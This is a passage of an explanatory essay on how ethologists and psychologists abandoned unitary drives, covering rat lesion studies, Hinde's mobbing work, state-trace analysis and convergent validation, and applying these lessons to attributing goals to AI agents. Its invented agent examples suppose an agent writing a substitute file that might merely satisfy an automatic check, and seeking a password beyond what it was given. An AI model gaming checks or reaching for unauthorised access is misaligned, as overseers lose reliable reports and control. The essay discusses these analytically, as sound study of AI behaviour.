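# Can goals be read off an AI's behavior? What ethologists learned about drives

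## What do "drive" and "goal" mean, and what does attributing one claim?

In the study of animal behavior, a drive is a supposed inner quantity that makes a whole group of behaviors, such as those involved in feeding, more or less likely. In their encyclopedia entry *Drives*, Young and Brown trace the word's arrival in American psychology to 1918, when Robert S. Woodworth borrowed it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy that makes it go. Over the following decades, psychologists used drives to explain why an animal feeds, fights or mates when it does, as did the early ethologists, zoologists who studied behavior as part of an animal's natural way of life. Many ethologists later abandoned the idea of a single drive behind each group of behaviors, and their reasons bear on the newer practice of attributing a goal, value or drive to an AI system based on its observed behavior.

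If a rat eats far more than the other rats in the laboratory, most people would say that it is hungry. People describe AI agents in a similar way. A language-model agent uses a language model, which is a program trained to produce text, to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent asked to get a piece of software running might find that it cannot download a file the installation needs. If it then tries a second server, searches the disk for an old copy, and finally writes a substitute for the file, most people would say that it wants to finish. Both examples are invented but plausible.

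Calling a rat "hungry" usually means more than that it eats a lot; otherwise the word would add nothing to the observation. The psychologist Carl J. Warden measured hunger, thirst and other drives by counting how often a rat would cross an electrified grid to reach food, water or a mate. Anyone who calls a heavy eater hungry predicts that it would also cross Warden's grid for food more often than its neighbors, though nobody has yet seen it do so. Which drive the observer names also changes the prediction. Young and Brown describe rats that lose salt in their urine after a surgeon removes their adrenal glands, and die within 10 to 15 days. With free access to a 3 percent salt solution, they drink several times the normal amount and survive. An observer who saw only the drinking might call these rats thirsty and expect plain water to work just as well, but it would not replace the salt they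 lose.

### Drive in Lorenz, Tinbergen and Hull

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, thought of a drive as something that builds up and runs out. Beer (1963), in *Ethology*, explains that in Lorenz's scheme each fixed behavior pattern had its own source of energy. As the energy accumulates, the animal starts to search. When it meets the right stimulus, a releasing mechanism opens, and the final act, such as swallowing prey, uses up the energy. This is called the hydraulic model because the energy is compared to liquid behind a valve. The model could explain why an animal that has just performed an act often ignores the stimulus for it, and why an animal long deprived of the stimulus may perform the act without it. Lorenz's hand-fed captive starling, for example, went through the whole sequence of catching and eating prey when no prey was there.

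Niko Tinbergen arranged the sources of energy in a hierarchy of centers in the nervous system. In his model, impulses flow down from a center for something broad, such as reproduction, to centers for narrower activities, and a particular stimulus has to release them at each level. In *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, Beer (2020) gives the example of a hawk searching for food. A flock of small birds, a lone pigeon and a young rabbit would each trigger a different, narrower set of hunting actions, and a catch would lead to killing, plucking and swallowing. Critics objected that nervous systems do not work like this, and Tinbergen largely conceded the point, according to Beer.

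Clark L. Hull, an American learning theorist, used "drive" in a more general sense. Hull's drive, written D, energizes whatever habits the surroundings arouse, while separate "drive stimuli" from a particular need strengthen only the responses relevant to that need. In the equation reproduced on the textbook page *hulls theory*, D multiplies the strength of the habit, so even a very strong habit produces no behavior when D is zero. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, called drive in this sense "an engine but not a steering gear" and identified it with the arousal system of the brain stem.

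"The rat is hungry" therefore means something different in each theory. For Lorenz, it means that energy specific to one feeding act has built up and that performing the act will discharge it. For Tinbergen, one higher center controls a whole family of acts. For Hull, it means that D is high, which should also invigorate habits unrelated to food and does not by itself direct the rat toward anything. Beer (1964), in the second part of *Ethology*, complained that two writers rarely used "drive" in the same sense. The word could refer to a mechanism, a quantity of energy, a tissue need, or the number of hours since the last meal.

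### A summary of behavior, or something inside?

Part of this confusion is about what kind of term "drive" is. In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. An intervening variable has no meaning beyond the observed relation it summarizes. A hypothetical construct refers to an entity or process that may exist but has not yet been observed.

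Their example of an intervening variable was electrical resistance. Suppose that 6 volts across a wire give a current of 2 amperes, and 12 volts give 4. The ratio of volts to amperes is 3 both times, and physicists call this ratio the resistance:

R = E / I

where E is the voltage and I the current. Someone who knows R can predict that 9 volts will give 3 amperes, and can do so without any opinion about what goes on in the metal. Beer takes the example a step further. Once a physicist explains the ratio by an obstruction to the flow of electrons, "resistance" has acquired extra meaning and is to that extent a hypothetical construct. It now makes sense to ask what does the obstructing, and whether heating the wire would change it. Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the "Strength" of Behavior*, offer the planet Neptune as the contrasting case. Adams and Leverrier each proposed an unseen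 planet to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and a planet is something that an astronomer can look for.

Ethologists tried to make drive respectable by moving it into the first category. A 1949 conference at Cambridge recommended replacing the older terms with "specific action potential", meaning an animal's readiness to perform a particular behavior in a particular situation. The term was meant to imply nothing definite about internal mechanisms. "Tendency" later became the usual word. In this usage, saying that a bird has a strong tendency to flee means that it will probably flee, because it has often fled in that situation before.

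This kind of statement is modest and useful, but it becomes circular when someone offers it as an explanation. Beer found an instance in a study of preening in terns by van Iersel and Bol, who appeared to define the tendencies to approach and to leave the nest by how probable each action was, and then explained the probabilities by the tendencies. Simon and colleagues describe the same circle in behaviorist psychology, in which a researcher infers a hidden factor from a piece of behavior, names that factor as the behavior's cause, and tends to look no further.

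It is easy to make the same shift from summary to cause when describing the language-model agent. "It wants to finish" may be shorthand for the fact that, in most of the recorded runs, the agent tried another route after a failure. "It tried another route because it wants to finish" explains nothing unless "wants to finish" means more than that. Hebb thought that MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction was often a matter of degree and that one theory could use both sorts of term. That seems right, as long as a writer does not define a term as a summary and then use it as a cause.

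Hypothetical constructs carry more risk, but they can also predict behavior that no summary of normal behavior would lead anyone to expect. An experiment by von Holst and Mittelstaedt shows how. A fly turns to follow stripes that move across its field of view, but not when its own movement makes the stripes sweep past. The classical account was that movement inhibits the reflex. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed instead that the nervous system compares the visual change a movement should produce with the change that arrives, and corrects any difference. They then rotated a fly's head through 180 degrees and glued it in place, which put the left eye on the right side. If movement simply inhibited the reflex, the operation should have made no difference to a moving fly. If the fly was correcting a difference, each correction would now make the difference larger. Whenever the fly moved, it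 spun in small circles until it was exhausted, as their proposal predicted.

### Four things called a goal

To attribute a goal to a system is to claim that its behavior is organized toward a particular outcome, but people who make this claim may mean any of four things.

The plainest sense of "goal" is the outcome that the system usually reaches. The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for two marks of goal-directedness in behavior itself: the system can reach the same end by different paths and from different starting points, and it compensates for disturbances on the way. The agent with the missing file seems to show both. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that any definition of this kind can work. A marble released anywhere in a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom, and nobody wants to say that the marble has a goal. A system can also have a goal without reaching it,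 as when a salmon heads for a home stream that has dried up.

An action can have side effects that are not its goal. In *Goals and Targets*, Butterfill (2021) describes swinging a small child around, which makes her laugh and breaks a vase. Only the laugh was the goal. Butterfill discusses a rule by which an observer might identify the goal without knowing anything about the actor's mind, which is to ask what outcome the means used would be a best available way of bringing about. This often works for people reaching for objects. It is less decisive for the agent, because writing a substitute file may be a good way to get the software running and an equally good way to satisfy an automatic check that it runs.

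A second use of "goal" refers to the effect for which natural selection favored a behavior. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of the day, mainly in response to light. On one well-known account, the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. But constant light is probably not the benefit that led selection to favor the movement. Okasha suggests that the benefit was something correlated with light level, such as safety from predators. For a language model, the nearest thing to selection is training, in which developers adjust the model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. What the trained model responds to can differ from what the developers scored, as light differs from safety in the plankton's case.

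A goal can also be an outcome that the system represents internally and that guides what it does. Only a goal of this kind makes a system goal-directed in the strong sense. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for it in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make that food unattractive. If the rat presses less, its behavior depends on whether the outcome is still worth having, whereas a rat that goes on pressing anyway is acting from habit. Dickinson also required that the animal be sensitive to whether its action causes the outcome, and argued that rats meet both requirements. Okasha finds the second too strict.

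Skillful behavior is weak evidence for this kind of goal. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to scan the ground before setting out. This looks very much like planning, but according to experiments that Okasha cites, the spider follows a simple rule about which way to move, based on whether it sees horizontal lines. The spider's case resembles that of the agent and its missing file, but it does not show that the agent also follows a simple rule.

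The last of the four belongs to the observer's description. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Given a record of choices, an analyst can search for the function under which those choices come closest to optimal, then call whatever scores highest the goal. The function need not exist anywhere inside the animal or the program. Evolutionary biologists do something similar, less formally, when they treat an organism as though it were trying to maximize its fitness. Okasha's example is the remark that female rats kill malformed offspring because they do not want to waste resources on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that there is no sharp line between having a goal and behaving as if one had it, and that the only question is whether the description is useful. Even on that view, a function that gives the highest score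 to exactly what the agent did at each step is a poor description, because it fits the record perfectly but does not help with anything else.

### What the attribution predicts

An observer has only an agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of situations it met and actions it took. The observer wants to know the agent's policy, the rule, usually probabilistic, that determines its action in each situation, including situations that have not come up. A trajectory is a small sample of what a policy can produce. The sample is especially small for a language-model agent, because the situation includes all the text in the model's context, down to the wording of the instructions, and any set of recorded runs covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

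Attributing a goal to an agent means guessing how it will act in many situations, including ones no one has observed. For example, someone who concludes that an agent wants to finish an installation expects that it will look for space if the disk fills up. They also expect that it may look for a password if it needs one, so the guess matters to whoever decides what the agent is allowed to access.

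Other guesses fit the same trajectory. The agent may be trying to pass the automatic check, or training may have left it with a habit of trying another command whenever an error message appears. Telling these apart requires changing the situation. In a version of Dickinson's test, the user could announce halfway through that nobody needs the software any more. An agent that was working toward something useful to the user should stop, while one that responds to error messages might well carry on. If the check is faulty and passes software that does not run, an agent that was trying to pass the check has no reason to keep working.

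A wrong attribution can go unnoticed for as long as conditions stay the same. In a pond, the plankton's response to light normally goes together with safety from predators, so an observer who believed it was steering by the predators would keep predicting its movements correctly. Those predictions would start to fail once the light came from a movable lamp. Ethologists had a similar experience with drives when different measures of what they had taken to be a single drive failed to rise and fall together.

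## Why did ethologists give up single drives?

Psychologists found the first clear failure of the single-drive idea. Researchers already knew that damage to the ventromedial nuclei of the hypothalamus, a small area at the base of the brain, makes a rat eat until it is obese. In 1950 the psychologist Neal Miller, working with Bailey and Stevenson, found that these rats worked less for food than other rats did. If they overate because they were very hungry, they should have worked harder.

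### Rats that overate but would not work for food

Psychologists of the period usually made an animal hungry by withholding food, then measured its hunger by how much it ate. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, for example, used the weight of food and water an animal consumed in the first hour after deprivation. By that measure, the rats with brain damage were very hungry. *Effects of Tegmental Lesions on Motivated Behavior in Rats* (Ehrlich, 1960) reviews the experiments and notes that such rats overeat as soon as they come out of the anesthetic, continue for several months, and may double their weight.

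Miller, Bailey and Stevenson put food in a box with a lid that the rat had to push off. The operated rats ate more than normal rats when the lid had no weight on it, but less when the experimenters added one. The experimenters also mixed bitter quinine into the food, at a level that did not disturb normal rats, and the obese operated rats ate significantly less.

This result is a dissociation, in which a change in conditions affects two measures of one supposed drive differently. After the operation, the animals ate more, but they worked less for food and tolerated less quinine. If hunger is a single quantity, it is unclear whether the operation raised or lowered it.

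Philip Teitelbaum found the same pattern in 1957 with a different task. His rats got their whole day's food by pressing a bar during a 12-hour session. The operated rats pressed more than normal rats and got more food when each reward took only a few presses, but they pressed less and got less when it took many. Sluggishness alone does not explain this, because a sluggish rat should press less however many presses a reward takes. Still, the operated rats were less active than normal ones and many were very fat, so pressing may have taken them more effort, which could explain some of the shortfall.

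The most popular explanation was that the operation had damaged whatever makes a rat stop eating. *Hunger and Satiety* describes this as a break with the older view that only increased hunger could cause overeating. The rats overate mainly by taking larger meals, which fits an animal that starts eating for the usual reasons and then has trouble stopping. On this account, how much a rat eats depends on both the mechanism that starts eating and the one that ends it, while its willingness to push a heavy lid depends mostly on the first.

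Two mechanisms may still be too few. Teitelbaum tested rats that had recently had the operation and were overeating but not yet fat. Quinine, which made obese operated rats eat much less, affected these rats as little as it affected normal ones. Teitelbaum suggested that the damage made rats overreact to the taste and texture of food, mostly to pleasant qualities at first and mostly to unpleasant ones once they were fat.

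Rats with damage farther out to the side of the hypothalamus refused ordinary laboratory food and starved to death even with plenty of it around them. But when Teitelbaum and his colleagues offered them a liquid diet right after the operation, the rats ate normally and kept their weight, and later they became obese. Neither too much hunger nor too little seems to explain both results.

### Three measures of hunger and thirst

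*Neuroscience*, a page about Miller's career, treats the overeating rats as a warning to use several measures. Miller made this argument himself in a 1956 paper on how drugs affect motivation. He considered three rival measures of hunger and thirst: the volume an animal consumed, how much it pressed a bar for food or water, and how much quinine it would tolerate before it stopped eating or drinking.

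Each of these measures is reasonable but can mislead. The size of the stomach limits how much an animal can eat at one sitting, however long it has fasted. A drug that makes a rat clumsy will reduce its bar-pressing even if the rat is as hungry as before. A drug that dulls a rat's sense of taste will make it tolerate more quinine. An experimenter who used only one measure could mistake any of these effects for a change in hunger.

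Two measures of thirst can also disagree when animals are made thirsty in different ways. Miller's laboratory had found that a chemical resembling one of the brain's own transmitters makes a rat drink when injected into the hypothalamus. *Tolerance for quinine under cholinergic versus deprivation induced thirst* (1973) compared this thirst with ordinary thirst from lack of water. The experimenters matched the animals for how much plain water they drank in separate tests, so by volume they were equally thirsty. But ten minutes after the injection, the strongest quinine solutions the stimulated animals accepted were significantly weaker than those the deprived animals accepted. After 25 minutes, the difference was no longer significant. Whether the two measures agreed therefore depended partly on when the experimenters took them.

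Sometimes the measures agree. Earlier researchers had shown that both the mouth and the stomach help to regulate drinking, but they had measured only how much the animals drank, so the effects might have been limited to drinking reflexes. Miller, with Sampliner and Woodrow, also measured the work that animals had learned to do for water. Water taken by mouth reduced later drinking more than the same amount injected slowly into the stomach, as the psychologist Judson Brown summarizes in *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961), and the learned work showed the same pattern.

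In another example, experimenters passed an electric current through the lateral hypothalamus of animals that had eaten their fill, and the animals began to eat again. They also did things they had learned to do for food. Rats pushed back a hinged door and pressed a bar, and goats put a foreleg on a food tray. Calling these animals hungry is a good summary of the current's effects.

The work an animal does for food may also be an unreliable measure of hunger, because some of it may have little to do with wanting to eat. In *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, Neuringer (1969) found that pigeons pecked a disk for grain even though identical grain was freely available, and that rats pressed a lever for pellets when free pellets were present. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be its own reward. Duncan and Hughes (1972), in *Free and operant feeding in domestic fowls*,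 saw the same behavior in chickens and found no clear effect of hunger on it.

Miller kept the word "drive" and defended it as a convenient summary of many such relations. Other psychologists doubted that one quantity could explain even feeding. According to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on influential papers about eating and drinking, P. T. Young stressed in a 1957 review that a single "appetite" factor never controls what an animal eats and how much, and that several factors always occur together.

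### An animal short of both food and water

The operated rats ate a lot but did little work for food. One can also imagine the opposite, where a dove that has gone several days without water works for food but does not eat it.

An observer would say the dove was hungry if they counted only its work, but not hungry at all if they looked only at what it ate.

This behavior would make sense if the dove were short of both food and water. It would work because it needs food, but leave the food uneaten because swallowing dry food would make its lack of water worse. Predicting what the dove will do would take at least two quantities, how short it is of food and how short it is of water. Their effects on working would also have to differ from their effects on eating, because the dove works but doesn't eat.

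### Hinde's case against the unitary drive

The main critic among ethologists was Robert Hinde, a British researcher who studied birds and later primates. Moreno, in *Robert Hinde*, describes him as well known for discounting Lorenz's drive model. In papers published in 1956, 1959 and 1960, Hinde argued that nerve cells do not store up energy as the models required. He also criticized the idea of a unitary drive, a single variable that accounts for every measure of a group of behaviors. This second criticism would have applied even if nerve cells did store energy.

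Hinde pointed out that an observer can measure even a single behavior pattern in several ways. In mobbing, for example, small birds gather around a predator such as an owl and call at it. If one inner quantity controlled mobbing, all the measures of it should change together. A chaffinch in which that quantity was high should start calling sooner after it sees the owl, call more often and more intensely, and keep going for longer. A poor imitation of an owl should be enough to start it calling, and it should take a stronger disturbance to make it stop or do something else.

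Measures of this sort often did not fully agree. *Ethology*, Beer's 1964 survey of the field, reports that Hinde found the correlation between them to be considerably less than complete. On its own, this is weaker evidence against a single drive than the results from rats. Imprecise measurement lowers a correlation, and measures that correlate only partly may still share a cause that explains some of their variation.

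Hinde's research on how mobbing wanes is harder to explain away. In Lorenz's scheme, a chaffinch that meets the same stimulus repeatedly uses up its energy for mobbing, and its response weakens until the energy builds up again. Hinde found that this could not account for the details. Some effects of repeated exposure wore off within seconds, others took minutes, and others lasted for weeks. In each of these time ranges, an effect could strengthen or weaken the response, and it could be specific to the stimulus the bird had seen or apply more widely.

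A single store of energy cannot behave like this, because it cannot be full again after a few minutes and still low several weeks later, or empty for one predator and full for another. Even much simpler behavior can wane in several ways at once. Roberts found that when an earthworm stops withdrawing from a repeated stimulus, several points on the path from its sense organs to its muscles have changed.

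Some later work on mobbing did use a single variable successfully. *The functional organization of anti-predator behaviour in the pied flycatcher* reports 12 years of experiments in which researchers presented dummy predators to more than 2,200 birds, in three German populations and one Spanish one. It describes the birds' mobbing movements and calls, and the relations between them, as a function of one "response strength". It also uses this variable to explain how a bird's mobbing builds up, continues after the stimulus has gone, and varies in calling rate from moment to moment.

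This contradicts Hinde less directly than it may seem to. The same study found that several internal and external factors raise or lower a flycatcher's readiness to mob. Many causes can feed into one quantity, which can then govern both the calls and the movements. The flycatchers show that the measures of a behavior are sometimes orderly enough for one number to describe them well, but a researcher has to find out whether they are.

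### One drive for too many purposes

Hinde also objected that "drive" was used to explain too much. In Lorenz's theory, as Beer sets it out, the energy specific to an act determines which behavior occurs, powers it, directs it, keeps it going after the stimulus has gone, and ends it. The same energy also explains why the behavior is easier to trigger at some times than at others. There was good reason to suspect that these things depend on different factors, and the word "drive" discouraged people from looking for them separately.

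For example, if eating stops because the acts of eating have used up their energy, it should not matter where the food goes after the animal swallows it. Brown describes experiments in which food left through an opening in the gullet before reaching the stomach. These animals generally ate more than their normal daily ration before they stopped, so food in the stomach must help to end a meal. But they did stop, at least for a while, even though no food had reached their stomachs.

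In a related experiment, a researcher put part of a dog's ration straight into its stomach just before a meal. The dog then ate less than usual, but more than it did after eating that part by mouth. The physiologist Grossman concluded that at least four things help end a meal: sensations in the mouth and throat, food in the stomach and intestine, nutrients in the blood, and nutrients stored in the tissues.

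Ethologists were finding that many other sequences of behavior also ended when the animal met a particular pattern of stimulation, whether or not it had just performed a vigorous final act. For instance, a bird on its nest might stop shifting about once the eggs felt right beneath it.

The idea of stored energy could also lead ethologists to draw distinctions without good evidence. Lorenz and Tinbergen separated stimuli that build up a drive from stimuli that release it. Hinde noted that many stimuli do both, and saw no good reason to assume a separate mechanism for each.

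Brown narrowed the term so that drive only energized behavior. An electric shock, for example, would raise an animal's drive and also produce sensations. These sensations, together with what the animal had learned, would determine which way it ran. Brown therefore spoke of different "sources of drive" instead of different drives. Hunger and thirst would be two sources of the same energizing quantity, much as in Hull's theory.

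This position is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask whether an animal is hungry, such as whether it will look for food rather than water. It also doesn't seem to explain the behavior of Miller's rats. If the operation raised their general drive, they should have pushed harder at the weighted lid, and if it lowered their drive, something else must explain why they ate so much.

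### Behaviors with one function and several causes

Changing the word from "drive" to "tendency" did not solve the problem, because researchers often still treated different measures as interchangeable without testing whether they agreed. In their study of terns, van Iersel and Bol judged a bird's "incubation tendency" by its tendency to sit, how far from the nest it landed after an alarm, how ready it was to leave when its mate came to take over, and how long it had been since it last incubated.

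Beer's studies of incubating gulls indicated that one of these measures could contradict the others. In an imaginary case, a gull lands very close to its nest after a scare, which suggests a strong tendency to incubate, but leaves as soon as its mate arrives, which suggests a weak one. The time since a bird last incubated is an especially odd measure because it isn't something the bird does. It is a condition that may or may not make the bird keener to sit, just as hours without food may or may not make a rat eat more. Anyone who uses it as a measure has assumed that it does make the bird keener, which is what needs to be tested.

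Older work had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Ethologists often grouped behaviors by what they achieve, so that everything an animal does to reproduce, for example, belonged to one instinct. They then tended to assume that the behaviors in a group shared an internal cause. Tests of this assumption, including Beer's own, showed that grouping behaviors by what they achieve need not give the same groups as grouping them by cause.

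Research on eggshell removal shows how different the two questions are. Black-headed gulls carry broken shells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. To find out what triggers this, Beer put shells in nests at other times in the breeding season. The gulls removed those too, along with other conspicuous objects. Tinbergen and his colleagues then tested a wide range of objects, and the gulls responded more strongly to those that stood out more against the nest and to those that looked more like real eggshells.

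Tinbergen's group also tested how removing shells benefits gulls. They set out artificial nests with eggs, some of which also contained a conspicuous object. Predators robbed significantly more of the nests with the object. In another test, each nest held a freshly broken shell, and half of the shells had been washed to remove the smell. After one night, predators had found the eggs in a significantly higher proportion of the nests with unwashed shells. Removing shells therefore seems to protect the eggs from animals that hunt by sight, such as crows, and those that hunt by smell, such as foxes and hedgehogs.

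The experiments give no support for a single "drive to protect the brood". A bright or shell-like object in the nest triggers shell removal. Chasing away a crow also protects the eggs, but the trigger is a crow. Natural selection favors gulls whose young survive, whether one mechanism inside the gull is responsible or a dozen unrelated ones. So even though both behaviors protect the brood, that is no reason to expect a gull that is quick to remove shells to be fierce toward crows too. To find out whether the two go together, someone would have to measure both in the same birds.

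Beer thought that people confuse causes with goals partly because of how they explain their own actions. People usually explain what they did by giving the purpose they had in mind, so when they see a gull carry off a shell, the purpose of the act seems to explain it too.

### Who kept the word

Hinde's criticism did not convince everyone. Hess published a review of ethology in 1962 that used "drive" throughout, and Beer complained that it did not cite Hinde's papers on the subject. Von Holst and von Saint Paul made chickens perform parts of their natural behavior by stimulating their brains with electrodes, and interpreted the results in terms close to Lorenz's. Beer admired the interpretation but doubted that the data required it, partly because the technique was too crude to show how the brain normally works. In *On Aggression*, published in German in 1963, Lorenz still described aggression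 as a drive that builds up inside an animal and needs an outlet.

Other ethologists used their measurements to work out how many variables they needed. In 1961 Wiepkema used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many measures. Beer thought this could make "tendency" a more exact term, because a researcher could identify a tendency with one of the variables from the analysis. Anyone who later proposed a physiological mechanism for the behavior would then have to show that the mechanism had the right properties.

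## What does it prove when measures of one drive disagree?

Wiepkema used factor analysis to estimate how many variables are needed to explain an animal's behavior. Psychologists have since worked out an exact test of the simplest possibility, that one variable is enough. The test depends only on whether the measures put the same conditions in the same order, not on how strongly they correlate.

### The single drive as a model

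Let D be the level of an animal's hunger. (Hull's D was a general drive, whereas this one stands for hunger alone.) An experimenter takes several measures, m₁, m₂ and so on, under several conditions, such as 12 or 24 hours without food. The single-drive hypothesis is then

mᵢ = fᵢ(D) for every measure i

where each fᵢ is a rule that turns a level of hunger into a score. Nobody needs to know these rules. One may be a straight line, while another climbs steeply and then levels off, as the amount eaten does when the stomach is full. The only requirement is that a hungrier animal never gets a lower score.

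Suppose rats eat more in condition a than in condition b. D must then be higher in a, because with an equal or lower D they would have eaten the same amount or less. A higher D can't lower any other measure. So if one drive accounts for all the measures, no two of them can rank a pair of conditions in opposite orders.

The numbers in this table are invented, and they break the rule once.

| Condition | Food eaten in an hour (grams) | Bar presses for food in an hour | Strongest quinine accepted (0 to 10) |
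|---|---|---|---|
| Just fed | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 hours without food | 4 | 30 | 3 |
| 24 hours without food | 7 | 60 | 5 |
| Brain operation, just fed | 9 | 50 | 4 |

All three measures put the first three conditions in the same order and show the operated rats as hungrier than rats that have gone 12 hours without food. But in the last two rows, the operated rats ate more than the 24-hour rats and pressed less, which would require their D to be both higher and lower than that of the 24-hour rats. Choosing different curves for f₁ and f₂ does not help, because the argument does not depend on their shape.

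Eating and pressing still correlate at .92 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) across these four conditions. In a similar example from *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025), moving a single point rules out a one-variable explanation but lowers the correlation only from .96 to .89.

Donald Bamber introduced the general method, state-trace analysis, in 1979. The analyst plots one measure against another, with a point for each condition, and works out from the pattern how many hidden variables must be changing. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that the one-variable model fits two measures exactly when no pair of conditions reverses. To show that a suitable D exists when there are no reversals, they add each condition's two scores. For eating and pressing, the first three rows of the table give 6, 34 and 67. Grams plus presses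 is a meaningless unit, but in these rows a higher total always goes with higher scores on both measures. The operated rats break this pattern because they ate more than the rats in the third row, even though their total is lower, at 59.

Unrelated measures can pass this test by luck. With two conditions and two measures, the orders will match half the time. With four conditions and three measures, they will all match only once in 576 times, if there are no ties. Even when luck is an unlikely explanation, a D made by adding up scores only redescribes them. *Ethology* reports Hinde's related point that a model doesn't help explain something if it corresponds too closely to it.

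### Replies to a reversal

A single drive could still explain the disagreement if one of the measures doesn't keep rising with hunger. A starving rat might run around more as it gets hungrier, then less as it weakens. Running could then fall while eating rises, even though only hunger is changing. Ashby and Bamber argue that researchers are too quick to assume that measures only rise. When one measure is plotted against the other, the points should still lie along a single bent curve if only one variable is changing, but they can spread over an area if two are. Telling these patterns apart takes many more than four conditions.

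Alternatively, one measure may rise with the hidden variable while the other falls. This is one way a single process could mimic a double dissociation, where two measures change in opposite directions. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that such mimicry is possible and proposed looking for a "reversed association" instead. This requires at least three conditions, with the two measures changing in the same direction between one pair and in opposite directions between another.

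The table shows this pattern. Rats that have gone 24 hours without food eat more and press more than rats that have just been fed, but operated rats eat even more and press less than the rats that went without food. The same reply would not rescue the idea of a single hunger drive in Miller's real rats. Going without food makes them work harder, so the operated rats' behavior can't be explained by supposing that hunger makes a rat work less.

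A better reply is that hunger is still a single quantity and the operation changed one of the measures. If fat rats find a bar harder to press, the same hunger will produce fewer presses in them. This may well be partly true. But an observer then has to know how fat a rat is, as well as how hungry it is, to predict how much it will press, so hunger alone no longer accounts for the measures.

A reversal therefore shows that at least one more variable is needed, given measures that rise with hunger, but not what that variable is. It might be a second component of hunger or something as dull as fatigue. Ashby and Bamber illustrate the problem with a cannon. An experimenter varies the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, then measures how high the ball goes, how long it stays up and how far away it lands. Without air resistance, the results depend on only two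 numbers, the ball's upward speed u and its horizontal speed h as it leaves the cannon:

height = u² / 2g

time in the air = 2u / g

distance = 2hu / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Height and time both depend on u alone, so they never rank two shots in opposite orders. Distance and height can. A ball fired at 100 meters per second and an angle of 45 degrees rises about 250 meters and lands about 1,000 meters away. At 75 degrees it rises to more than 460 meters but lands only about 500 meters away.

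So the cannon needs two variables, but the measurements don't settle how many processes it involves. We could count one, because Newton's laws explain the whole flight. We could also count two, either the explosion that sets the speed and the aiming that sets the direction, or the vertical motion, which gravity affects, and the horizontal motion, which it doesn't. Similarly, a rat whose eating and pressing reverse might have two hunger mechanisms in its brain, or one mechanism with two quantities that can vary.

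### Why a weak correlation proves less

Imperfect correlations are much easier to reconcile with a single drive. Suppose that two measures both depend on hunger, but that each also has disturbances of its own, such as a noise that startles the rat during one test:

m₁ = D + e₁ and m₂ = D + e₂

Suppose also that the disturbances are unrelated to hunger and to each other, and that each varies as much as hunger does. The correlation between the measures is then the variance of hunger divided by the total variance of either measure, or 1 / (1 + 1) = .5. Hunger is still the only cause the two measures share.

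Ceilings also weaken correlations. A rat might eat 7 grams after 24 hours without food and no more after 48, because its stomach is full, while its pressing continues to increase. Thresholds do the same at the low end of the scale. A slightly hungry rat may eat more than a well-fed one, though neither will cross Warden's electrified grid. Neither a ceiling nor a threshold can produce a reversal by itself.

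A treatment can therefore change one measure and not another even if a single drive underlies both. Psychologists often take such results as evidence of separate processes. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a study of how people understand others' thoughts and feelings, describes such results as neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one dimension.

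Chance can also produce reversals that would disappear with more animals. If operated rats eat more and press less, the experimenter has to show that both differences are too large to be accidental. Comparing individuals instead of conditions has similar problems. Studies of unconscious thought, for example, often compare how well people do a task with how aware they are of what guided them. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* reports that such paired scores are generally not enough to rule out a single process behind both.

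Hinde's work on the waning of mobbing suggests where to look for a real reversal. One chaffinch could be shown a stuffed owl many times, and another a toy dog. If some of the waning is specific to what each bird has seen, the first might mob the dog more strongly than the second does, but mob the owl more weakly. A single level of mobbing drive in each bird could not explain that reversal.

### When measures agree for the wrong reason

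Measures of hunger might also rise and fall together because they all reflect something other than hunger. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to check for this. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, which they called convergent validation. These measures should also agree better with each other than with measures of other traits, which is discriminant validation. A researcher therefore needs at least two traits and two methods. With only one method, a high correlation could come from the traits or from the method.

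One example is a 1937 study by Anderson, who measured hunger, thirst and sex drive in rats. The two methods were an obstruction box, where the rat had to cross a barrier, and an activity wheel, where it ran. In the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated .87. When Anderson repeated the wheel tests, the correlation between the first and second scores was .83 for hunger and .92 for thirst. A rat's running when thirsty therefore predicted its running when hungry about as well as another test of hunger did.

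Hunger and thirst were highly correlated when both were measured in the wheel, but correlations between different drives were much lower, from .31 to .43, when one was measured in the wheel and the other in the box. The wheel scores seem to reflect mostly how much a particular rat runs, whatever it lacks. Someone who had only those scores might conclude that hunger and thirst were the same drive, which a follower of Hull might call D. Campbell and Fiske attributed the high correlation to the apparatus, though they noted that related drives could explain some of the weaker agreement between box and wheel.

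One of the checks was whether two measures of the same drive, one from the box and one from the wheel, correlated more strongly with each other than either did with a different drive measured on the other apparatus. The hunger measures passed, with a correlation of .48. The thirst measures failed because their correlation was only .33, lower than three of the four correlations between thirst on one apparatus and a different drive on the other.

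The check matters even when there are no reversals. If eating, pressing and quinine tolerance all rank the conditions in the same order, one variable may be enough to describe them. But if measures of thirst follow that order just as closely, "hunger" is probably the wrong name for the variable.

### The economy of one variable

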